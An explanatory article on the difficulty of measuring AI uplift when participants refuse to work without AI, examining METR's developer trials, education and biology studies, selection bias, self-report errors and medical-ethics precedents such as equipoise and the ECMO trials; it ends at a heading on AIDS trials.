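# Measuring AI uplift when no one will accept the control condition

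## What an uplift study compares and why it needs people without AI

An uplift study is an experiment that measures AI uplift, the change that having artificial intelligence (AI) causes in a person's performance, relative to a stated comparison condition. Researchers give some participants an AI system, ask others to work without one (the AI-free condition), and compare the results. By 2026, researchers were struggling to find people for the AI-free condition. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more software developers turned down a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, because they did not want to work without AI. Those who decline tend to expect the most from AI, so researchers lose the participants they most need.

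Such studies cover very different kinds of work. In software, METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), based on data from February to June 2025. In education, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) studied 211 undergraduates who had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They could use AI in some computer labs but not in others. Everyone then took a test unaided. Students from the labs that allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%, and they were still 3.9 points ahead a week later.

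The third kind of study concerns misuse. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. One arm had only the internet, while the other also had leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

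The word "uplift" suggests a gain, but the effect can be zero or negative. Organisations also define the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that the research institute RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from AI access, that Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the difference between one model version and the next.

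AI companies have committed to safety frameworks with risk thresholds, and uplift studies are one source of evidence on whether a model has crossed one. Regulators want evidence too. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, and that state laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate the company's own AI research. This is a question about uplift, though METR relied mainly on tests of the model's capabilities. Labour ministries and employers want to know whether AI helps people do their jobs better. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot with 500 participants, in which people with AI scored 25% higher on common workplace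 tasks than people without it and took about as long.

### The column nobody can fill in

Statisticians treat each person in these trials as having two potential outcomes, the result they would get with AI and the result they would get without it. If Yᵢ(1) is the number of hours worker *i* would need with AI and Yᵢ(0) is the number without it, then AI saves that worker Yᵢ(0) − Yᵢ(1) hours. Here are four invented workers facing the same task.

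| Worker | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Chloe | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 2 |

A real study never produces this table, because once Ana has done the task with AI, she cannot do it for the first time without AI. Asking her to guess the missing number is a poor substitute. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who had worked without AI overestimated how much it would have improved their scores. Hong and colleagues saw a similar pattern over eight weeks in the laboratory. The internet-only group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the group that had AI grew less convinced that it did.

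Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't can hide the time AI saves. Suppose Ana and Ben, who gain most from AI, choose to use it, and Chloe and Dev don't. Both pairs average 5 hours, so an observer would conclude that AI saves no time. But it saves Ana 6 hours and Ben 2, because without it they would have averaged 9 hours.

Random assignment makes who gets AI independent of how they would have done without it. With four workers, there are six ways to pick two for the AI group. If chance picks Ana and Dev, the AI group averages 4.5 hours and the others 7, an apparent saving of 2.5 hours. The other five draws give savings of 0, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 4. The six figures average exactly 2, the true saving, although no single draw produces it. Any one small trial can therefore be far off, but the errors are not systematically too high or too low, and they shrink as the number of participants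 grows. The AI-free group's times stand in for the times the AI group would have had without AI, which the trial cannot observe.

The argument holds only if "with AI" means the same thing for everybody and each person's result doesn't depend on what other participants received. The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had trouble with both requirements. Providers change their models during a study, sometimes without announcing it, and participants who share a classroom or laboratory pass on what they have learned.

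### Which effect, for whom, on which tasks

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is designed to estimate, defined by the effect, the people, the tasks and the comparison. For the four invented workers, it is the average number of hours that AI saves them on that one task, compared with no AI.

The choice of tasks alone can greatly change the measured uplift. A METR (2026) note on how people reallocate their work gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so the day's output rises from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests. The old output takes 8 hours without AI and 6 with it, an uplift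 of 8/6, or 33%. The new output takes 12 hours without AI and 8 with it, an uplift of 12/8, or 50%. The uplift in the value of the work is somewhere between the two, depending on how well pull requests substitute for documents.

The gap widens as AI gets better at some tasks than at others. In a second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. METR calculates an uplift of 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones, and 124% under one simple formula for value. All three figures are for the same engineer using the same tool. METR's inequalities rely on the strong assumption that people divide their time sensibly and judge correctly where AI helps them.

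Participants do not always follow their random assignment, so researchers must also choose which effect to estimate. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between the groups as assigned, whether or not participants followed their assignment. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to answer by email, with or without a built-in AI assistant. Only 84% of those who had the assistant used it, and an estimated 13% of the control group used some other AI. The reported gains, 1.24 standard deviations for less educated participants and 0.83 for the more educated, are intention-to-treat effects, so they measure the effect of access to the assistant. The complier effect, which is the effect of use on people who follow their assignment, is a separate estimand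 and requires further assumptions.

Excluding participants who did not follow the study plan can bias the comparison between groups. Hong and colleagues report results with and without such exclusions for one of their tasks, growing cells in culture. Among all 153 participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). The second result is less reliable despite its lower P value. Attendance came after assignment, so having AI may have affected who kept coming, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups were alike.

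### Four comparisons that go by one name

The choice of comparison causes the most confusion. Most readers will think of AI against no AI, but even then the control group has some technology. The novices in the biology trial had Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. One practitioner in Paskov and colleagues similarly noted that programmers already had autocomplete before AI assistants such as Copilot.

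A newer study design compares new AI with last year's AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5 they reached the older model's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design is attractive because nobody has to give up AI. But the 1.8 figure compares two AI systems and doesn't measure how much either one helps relative to no AI. If the reference point moves up with every study, a large total change can look like a series of small ones, a danger that an interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers therefore still need to compare AI with no AI occasionally.

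Other trials compare a supplied tool with whatever people already use. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compares an AI tutor called Medly with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science, the exams English pupils take at about 16. After adjustment, pupils with the tutor averaged 13.95 marks, compared with 11.39 for those revising as usual. If usual revision already includes a chatbot, as it probably does for many teenagers, the 2.56-mark difference is the value of this tutor over that chatbot and understates the value of AI over no AI. The same caution applies to a much larger trial. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors built for their own classes and found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on exams taken without AI. That gain is the effect of adding those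 tools to a course whose students may well have been using ChatGPT at home throughout.

The least noticed difference is between a worker deprived of AI and a worker who never had it. Years of daily use may let skills lapse, or may teach the worker things they would not otherwise know. Suppose Ana needs 4 hours with AI and 10 without it today, but needed only 8 without it before she ever used it. Taking AI away from her today would show an uplift of 6 hours, while giving it to her earlier self would have shown 4. Nobody knows how large this gap is in practice, or even which uplift is larger. Cruces and colleagues removed the assistant straight after the task and found that people who had used it did no worse than the control group on follow-up questions. But Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI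 scored substantially worse on an unaided test. Participants in both experiments used AI only briefly, so neither result is much of a guide to someone who has worked with it for two years.

Kelly and colleagues observe that many capability thresholds in safety policies refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether the human already has AI. The same model could therefore seem harmless if the comparison is with last year's model but alarming if it is with a search engine.

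### Four ways to reject the AI-free condition

People who will not work without AI can refuse at different points in a study, and the harm to its results depends on when they do. A hypothetical large trial draws equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. The true average saving from AI is 2 hours, but everyone like Ana refuses to work without it.

| What the Anas do | Saving the trial finds | Where a remedy has to start |
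|---|---|---|
| Decline to enrol | 0.67 hours | The offer made to participants |
| Hold back the tasks they want AI for | 0.67 hours | The choice of tasks |
| Drop out if assigned to work without AI | 1 hour | Follow-up of those who leave |
| Stay, and use AI anyway | 0.5 hours | Records of actual use, and the analysis |

If the Anas decline to enrol, the trial correctly estimates the average saving of the other three types, (2 + 1 − 1)/3. No analysis can recover the Anas' saving, because they left no data. The trial also lacks equipoise for them. Equipoise is real uncertainty about which arm is better, and it usually makes random assignment ethical. To enrol them, researchers have to change what they offer. They can give participants AI later, nudge them instead of banning AI, pay them, or give them an older AI system.

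Developers who hold back tasks distort the result in the same way as people who decline to take part. If the four rows of the earlier table were four tasks on one developer's list, and the developer never submitted the first, the arithmetic would be identical. But recruiting more people would not help, because they could hold back tasks too. Researchers can instead set the tasks themselves, or assign each person, rather than each task, to a condition. METR acknowledges that under the second option more developers will decline to enrol, because someone who would tolerate doing half their work without AI may not tolerate doing all of it that way.

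Dropping out after assignment is harder to reason about. Suppose the Anas drop out of the group without AI but stay in the AI group. The AI group averages 5 hours and the other group averages (8 + 6 + 4)/3 = 6. The difference of 1 hour matches neither the true effect for all four types (2 hours) nor the true effect for the three that stayed (0.67 hours). In the trial of the Medly tutor, 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the tutor group never took the final test. The trial understates the tutor's benefit if the missing control pupils were the weaker ones, and overstates it if they were the stronger ones. Researchers can address this problem by continuing to collect results from people who leave. Where that fails, they can calculate how much the missing results could change the estimate.

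In the last case the Anas stay and quietly use AI, which lowers the AI-free average to (4 + 8 + 6 + 4)/4 = 5.5 hours. Drug trials seldom have this problem, one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, because the control group probably cannot get the drug. Chatbots are available to anyone with a phone. Even after Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the laptops and the network, 4 of 76 control participants reported occasional use. In this case, researchers still have everyone's outcomes, so the half-hour difference is a sound intention-to-treat effect. If they also know who used AI, they can use the original coin flip as an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing AI use, to estimate the effect of use among the people who complied.

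## How refusals distorted METR's second developer trial

In METR's second trial of AI coding tools, developers declined to enrol, held back tasks and left AI-free tasks unfinished. These problems were far smaller in METR's first trial, which used nearly the same design and had ended only two months earlier.

### The first trial, February to June 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers choose their own tasks, 246 in all, from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded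 their screens and reported the time they spent, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

The trial found that AI slowed the developers down by 19%. Beforehand, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers had to define each task before the coin flip because AI can inflate measures of output such as lines of code or pull requests. Someone with an AI assistant may write longer code or split one change into three, and so look more productive on those measures. The time spent on a task defined in advance is harder to distort.

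Becker and colleagues examined 54 recordings of AI-free work and found AI use in only three, at least one of which was apparently accidental. Developers failed to get to seven AI-free tasks and six AI-allowed ones. Among developers who missed no tasks this way, the slowdown was 21%. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because a task proved too hard, and told METR that the ban on AI was not the reason.

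This result comes from early 2025 and from an unusual kind of work. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warned that AI could instead save developers a lot of time if the AI were better or the project were small and new.

### The second trial, from August 2025

The second trial enrolled 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task with little supervision. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour.

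| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |
| Speed with AI (without AI = 1) | 0.84 | 1.22 | 1.04 |

METR does not trust the new figures. Besides the refusals to enrol, 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

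One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If METR paid for every hour, the developer would have earned $100 for such a task with AI and $1,000 without it, but the chance of an extra $900 did not persuade them to list it.

### The sign and the regression

In both trials METR estimated the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

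A negative S therefore means that AI saved time. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread, since a negative speedup sounds like a slowdown. For returning developers, the estimate moved from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes their result as "essentially unchanged", which makes sense only if the reviewers took −18% to mean 18% more time.

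Percentages of time also differ from percentages of speed. A developer who needs 18% less time works 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as fast, a gain of 22%.

A simple comparison of average times would be noisy, because some tasks take ten minutes and others a day. Becker and colleagues instead fitted this equation:

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI is allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

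The effect of AI is then S = e^β − 1. In the first trial β was about 0.174, so S was e^0.174 − 1 ≈ 0.19, the 19% effect. On a log scale, doubling and halving are equal and opposite changes, so a few very long tasks cannot dominate the result.

The equation includes the forecast to adjust for task difficulty. In the first trial, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on a raw comparison of averages. But by chance they were also somewhat harder, as developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks. Adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%. The adjustment doesn't introduce bias, because developers made their forecasts before the coin flip. Developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about how AI would change those times.

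### What happens when developers hold back tasks

The coin flip is fair only to the tasks that reach it. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a developer has 100 tasks. On 60 of them AI barely helps, and the work takes 0.95 of the time it would take by hand. On the other 40 it takes half the time. Because the regression works with logarithms, the relevant average is the geometric mean:

0.95^0.6 × 0.5^0.4 ≈ 0.73

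The true saving is about 27%. Now the developer holds back three quarters of the tasks on which AI helps most, leaving 60 of the first kind and 10 of the second:

0.95^(60/70) × 0.5^(10/70) ≈ 0.87

The trial now shows a saving of 13%, less than half the true figure.

The bias shrinks if only some developers behave this way. If 40% of developers held back tasks as above and the rest submitted everything, the ratio would be about 0.77, a saving of 23%. METR similarly argues in its own defence that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. Its survey asked whether developers held tasks back, but to correct the estimate, METR would also need to know how many tasks they withheld and how much time AI would have saved on each. The trial has no data on tasks that nobody submitted.

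### What happens when AI-free tasks go unfinished

METR at least knows that an unfinished task existed and which condition it was in, but unfinished tasks can still badly distort the estimate. Suppose each arm has four tasks that would take 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours by hand, and AI cuts each time by a quarter. The geometric mean is 2.83 hours without AI and 2.12 with it, so a complete trial would show the correct 25% saving. If the developer gives up on the 8-hour task in the AI-free arm, the mean of the remaining three is 2 hours, and AI appears to make work 6% slower.

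METR's regression controls for developers' forecasts of how long each task would take, which corrects part of this bias. If the developer had predicted that the abandoned task would take 8 hours, the regression accounts for the remaining AI-free tasks being easier. It cannot account for a task that was forecast to take 2 hours but needed 8, and such tasks are surely among the most likely to be abandoned.

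The developer who finished no AI-free tasks could also bias the estimated effect of AI. The first trial's main regression had no separate baseline for each developer. A regression like that would compare this person's AI-assisted times with other people's AI-free times. If the person is habitually slow, or tends to forecast too little time, AI would look less helpful than it is. Adding a baseline for each developer would prevent this, but this developer would then contribute nothing to the estimate.

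Unfinished work can make AI look better as well as worse. A developer might abandon AI-free tasks that are quick but tedious, which would raise the average time for the remaining AI-free tasks.

### Is METR's estimate a lower bound?

METR argues that its estimate is likely a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers' productivity. The developers who declined to take part expected the most from AI, as did those who withheld tasks, so these omissions should make the measured saving too small. That conclusion holds only if the missing developers and tasks really had more to gain from AI, and if no other flaw in the trial raises the estimate by as much.

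The first of these conditions could hold even though developers forecast poorly in the first trial. They don't need to know how much time AI saves, only roughly which tasks it saves more time on. An outside reanalysis of the data METR released gives some evidence that they do. It put the time saving at 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. The analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large gap, and did not calculate margins of error, so the pattern is only suggestive.

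The same reanalysis estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest saving was 25%. It also estimated that if half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those that had gained most, the overall saving would rise from 6% to about 20%. This is a guess about people nobody observed, who may not resemble anyone who stayed. Cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 saves 90%, far more than any saving in that calculation.

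The pay cut makes the second condition harder to defend. METR believes rising expectations of AI were the main reason for refusals, but accepts that lower pay probably contributed. Some people may have left only because $50 an hour was too little, and it is unclear whether they would have gained more or less from AI than those who stayed. If they were mostly senior maintainers, who know their code best, the first trial suggests AI would have helped them less than average. Losing them would then make the measured saving too large.

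The change in pay also makes the two trials harder to compare. The tools improved between the first trial's +19% and the second's −18%, but pay fell too, and the second figure covers only 10 of the original 16 developers. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase. The new developers' estimated saving was only 4%, even though some of them worked on smaller, less mature projects, where AI ought to help more. The intervals are so wide that the gap between new and returning developers could easily be chance.

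By the time of the second trial, some developers were running agents on several tasks at once, which METR (2026) notes in a progress report also complicates any measure based on time per task. In early 2025, a developer typically worked on one task at a time and spent about 4% of AI-allowed time waiting for the AI. A developer using an agent might now spend 10 minutes briefing it, work on something else for the 40 minutes it runs, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. If the same task would take 50 minutes by hand, it takes 20% longer with AI when the developer records the full 60 minutes from start to finish, but 60% less time when the developer records only the 20 minutes of attention.

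Neither answer is quite right, because the 40 minutes weren't wasted, but switching between tasks takes time and people don't always switch back promptly. Ruby, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, recalls looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, though less so during the study. In the first trial, METR could check reported times against screen recordings, and the two gave almost the same slowdown (24% and 25%). But when three agents are working at once, a screen recording doesn't show which task a given minute belongs to.

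Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The time comparison understates AI's benefit if they did more with it, and overstates that benefit if they were more careful without it.

METR is probably right about the direction of the selection bias. The 18% and 4% estimates still aren't strict lower bounds, because errors in timing or quality could offset that bias, and both confidence intervals include a slowdown from AI. METR thinks the central estimate is probably a bad proxy for the real effect. Its belief that developers were faster with AI by early 2026 rests partly on conversations with them.

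### Why asking developers is no substitute

A survey needs no AI-free condition, so people who would refuse the trial can still answer, but their answers may be badly wrong. In the first trial, developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, which was 39 percentage points away from the measured result. Economists and machine-learning researchers who had read a detailed description of the study did worse, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively. In a post on how it communicates research, METR (2025) described people's inability to estimate their own speed-up as a more robust finding than the slowdown.

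Subtracting a standard correction from every self-report would not work, because people can also underestimate their gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which developers completed a set exercise 56% faster with AI but estimated their gain at about 35%. Subtracting 39 points from that estimate would have indicated a small slowdown, when the measured gain was large.

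Overestimates look more common across the research. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of work on coding assistants, found that studies of perceived productivity are more positive than those with objective measures or statistical tests. Question wording may be part of the reason. If a survey asks people whether they agree that AI makes them more productive, someone AI has slowed down can only disagree, which is the same answer someone would give if AI had no effect on them.

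Developers can also judge their own speed correctly but overlook problems they create for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but code review time and bugs per developer had both grown several times faster than those gains.

METR (2026) tried to get more useful answers by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Besides speed, it asked about value, meaning how much more useful work people produced because of AI. One of the three value questions was how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times.

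Asking about value in several ways let METR check whether people's answers were consistent. They agreed moderately well, although two questions designed to give matching answers produced noticeably different ones. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because a person can be consistently wrong. The median respondent put the gain from AI in March 2025 at 1.3 times, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. These results don't contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and work, but the survey cannot show whether respondents remembered correctly.

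The respondents were not typical either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result, which may have made them more accurate or led them to overcorrect. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

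The survey also asked what people would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This is consistent with people finding AI valuable, but METR considers it weak evidence because nobody had to pay and much of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

### Faster at which tasks?

AI changes which tasks people do. This can explain why the gain in value was smaller than the threefold speed-up, even if everyone judged their speed correctly. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that, under certain assumptions, the uplift in value lies between the uplift on the old tasks and the uplift on the new ones. For METR's engineer, these were 33% and 50%.

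With AI, the engineer could do the old eight-hour day's work in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of everything. If the engineer chooses a different mix, it must be worth at least as much, so the lower limit on the rise in value is 33%. The upper limit is 50%, because the engineer could have done two thirds of the new output in the old day without AI but preferred the old mix, which must therefore have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new output.

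The argument assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people know where AI helps. The second assumption seems doubtful after the first trial. Its developers could choose to work without AI on any task, so if they had correctly judged where AI helps, having access to it should not have made them slower.

The upper limit can also be far too high to be useful. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick. One of the two researchers behind *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt, which reduced months of work to minutes. But he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. METR's survey report similarly describes an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have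 taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't speed up the other nine tenths, the speed-up for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, even if the website matters very little.

Records of what people do with AI have the same weakness. METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of coding agents, and the researcher responsible treats the result as a soft upper bound on true uplift. People may save 90% of the time on the tasks they give to an agent without producing ten times as much value.

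The second trial would have had this problem even if developers had cooperated fully. METR suspects that the tasks in both its trials were somewhere between the old mix and the new one, which makes it hard to say how the measured saving relates to value. In the second trial, developers held back some of the tasks AI does best, which lowers the measured saving. Some also said that having agents had shifted the tasks they attempted towards AI's strengths, which raises it. METR cannot tell how much each effect contributed.

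METR has proposed six ways forward: shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay; observational data; better questionnaires combined with records of how people spend their time; fixed tasks, which it has since piloted with two AI systems; tests of what agents can do alone; and assigning each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. The intensive experiments and the assignment by developer would still need people willing to work without AI, and so would fixed tasks if one group has no AI.

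## When withholding a treatment becomes a harm

Developers' reluctance to work without AI has a long precedent in medicine, where patients and doctors who already believe in a treatment don't want it assigned at random. Medical researchers have had to ask both whether a trial is ethical and whether anyone will join it, and the answers can differ.

### Whose uncertainty counts

The legal scholar Charles Fried brought the term equipoise into research ethics in a 1974 book. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) summarises his version, in which a doctor may offer a patient a place in a randomised trial only if the doctor is uncertain which treatment is better, and a doctor who prefers one treatment must recommend it.

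Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, objected that requiring researchers to have no preference between treatments would block almost every trial. People usually test a new drug because early evidence favours it, so they have a preference before the first patient enrols. Those who start out undecided may soon form one. Each pair of patients contributes equally to the final statistics, so a doctor who worries about continuing near the end should logically have worried after the first result.

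Freedman proposed clinical equipoise instead, which requires that experts disagree with one another. Suppose 60 of 100 specialists are sure that treatment B is better and 40 are sure that treatment A is. Under Fried's rule, none of them could enrol a patient, because none is uncertain. Under Freedman's, all of them could, provided they accept that the colleagues who disagree are competent. Outside the trial, a patient's treatment would depend on which specialist they saw. Freedman also required that a successful trial be capable of settling the disagreement, which rules out trials too small or too artificial to change anyone's mind.

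Clinical equipoise makes a trial permissible, but it doesn't oblige anyone to take part. Freedman thought doctors with a strong preference should disclose it, and that patients who trust their own doctor over the wider profession have a right to decline. He also cited a breast cancer trial that closed for lack of patients, largely because the doctors meant to enrol them had already made up their minds.

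### Limiting risk instead

Miller and Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, argue that equipoise wrongly combines two principles: that a trial should ask a question whose answer nobody knows, and that no participant should receive a treatment that doctors know to be inferior. A trial can meet the first principle but break the second. For example, researchers comparing a new antidepressant with a placebo don't know which will do better, but they do know that existing drugs beat a placebo. Comparing the new drug with an existing one may not show whether it works. Depression comes and goes and many patients improve on a placebo, so two drugs could do equally well even if neither had any effect.

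Miller and Brody also deny that researchers owe participants everything that doctors owe patients. Defenders of equipoise let researchers assign treatments at random and perform lumbar punctures purely to learn something useful to other people, though doctors do neither in ordinary care. They might also approve a brain-imaging study that leaves depressed people untreated for six weeks while rejecting a six-week placebo trial that carries the same risk.

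Miller and Brody's alternative is to forbid exploitation. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, reduce this to two tests. Researchers must not expose people to excessive risk for the sake of science, and participants must understand that they are joining an experiment, not receiving personal care. Miller and Brody treat such rules as limits, so even very valuable results cannot justify an unacceptable risk. Placebo trials for hay fever or ordinary headaches can meet these rules. Freedman and two colleagues had already objected to such trials in 1996, because someone who goes to a clinic about hay fever evidently wants relief. Their argument has some force for AI too, since people who use a tool all day may mind losing it more than an outsider would expect.

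Despite the criticism, Heynemann and colleagues still defend equipoise for conventional late-stage trials, but they recommend adding other tests when a newer design makes equipoise hard to establish.

### The artificial lung and the single control baby

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through an artificial lung. In the early 1980s, Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan used it on newborns with persistent pulmonary hypertension, a condition in which too little blood flows through the lungs. About 80% of these babies had died under conventional treatment, and about 80% survived with ECMO. *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine* (Worrall, 2008) recounts that the team was already convinced ECMO worked, but believed other doctors would accept only a randomised trial.

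The team chose a design that would expose few babies to the treatment it thought worse. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, describes it as drawing from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. If a baby survived, the researchers added a ball for the treatment it had received, and if it died they added one for the other treatment. The first baby drew ECMO and lived. The second drew conventional treatment and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. If every later baby on ECMO survived, the chance that the next eight would all draw it was

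3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × … × 10/11 = 3/11, or about 27%.

All 11 babies treated with ECMO survived, including two treated after the team reached its planned total, and the only control baby died.

This design spared babies the conventional treatment, but it produced almost no evidence about how they would have done on it. The only baby in the control group was also the sickest in the study, and another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies had survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

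Ware and colleagues at two Harvard hospitals therefore ran a second trial, with equal chances of each treatment until four babies had died in either group. All nine babies on ECMO survived, while four of the ten controls died. The researchers then gave ECMO to the next 20 babies, of whom 19 survived. In the hospitals' own records, only two of 13 similar babies (15%) had survived, compared with 60% of the controls. ECMO therefore raised survival by 85 percentage points when compared with the records, but by 40 when compared with babies treated at the same time. The numbers are so small that chance could explain the gap between the records and the controls, and Ware acknowledges that his team had searched the records for a group with high mortality. Still, anyone who replaces an AI-free group with old data on how long tasks took should expect the same problem.

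Statisticians disagreed about whether the second trial should have been larger or should not have been run at all. In a published reply to Ware, Donald Berry argued that the earlier evidence already favoured ECMO and that giving babies anything else was unethical. Stuart Pocock, whom Worrall quotes, thought 19 randomised babies were too few, and that stopping early might have led to deaths elsewhere by prolonging doctors' doubts. Macrae and Field (2016), two of the British trialists, give Pocock some support in *Our study 20 years on*, where they recall that the poor quality of the two American trials held back the wider spread of ECMO.

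Both American trials also dealt with likely refusals by randomising the babies first and seeking consent only from parents whose baby would get ECMO. In the Harvard trial, parents of the control babies never learned that there was a trial. Ware defended the method by arguing that parents would otherwise face a frightening request about surgery their child might not receive. Worrall suspects that the researchers feared parents would demand ECMO. *Zelen randomization* reports that parents from a newborn trial were evenly split when asked about this method, and that those whose babies had been controls were more likely to object.

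*UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) finally reported a trial large enough to convince most doctors. It covered 185 newborns with severe respiratory failure from 55 hospitals. Of the 93 randomly assigned to ECMO, 30 died (32%), compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care (59%). The organisers stopped recruiting early because ECMO's advantage was so clear. At the ECMO group's death rate, about 30 of the controls would have died instead of 54. A bigger trial in 1985 would also have had deaths among its controls, but it might have settled the matter ten years sooner.

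Even then, the trial settled some outcomes better than others. Among the children doctors followed to age one, one in each group had a severe disability, while ten in the ECMO group and six in the other had milder impairments. More ECMO babies had lived to be assessed, so these counts alone cannot show whether the treatment caused any harm.

### Patients who broke the rules of AIDS trials

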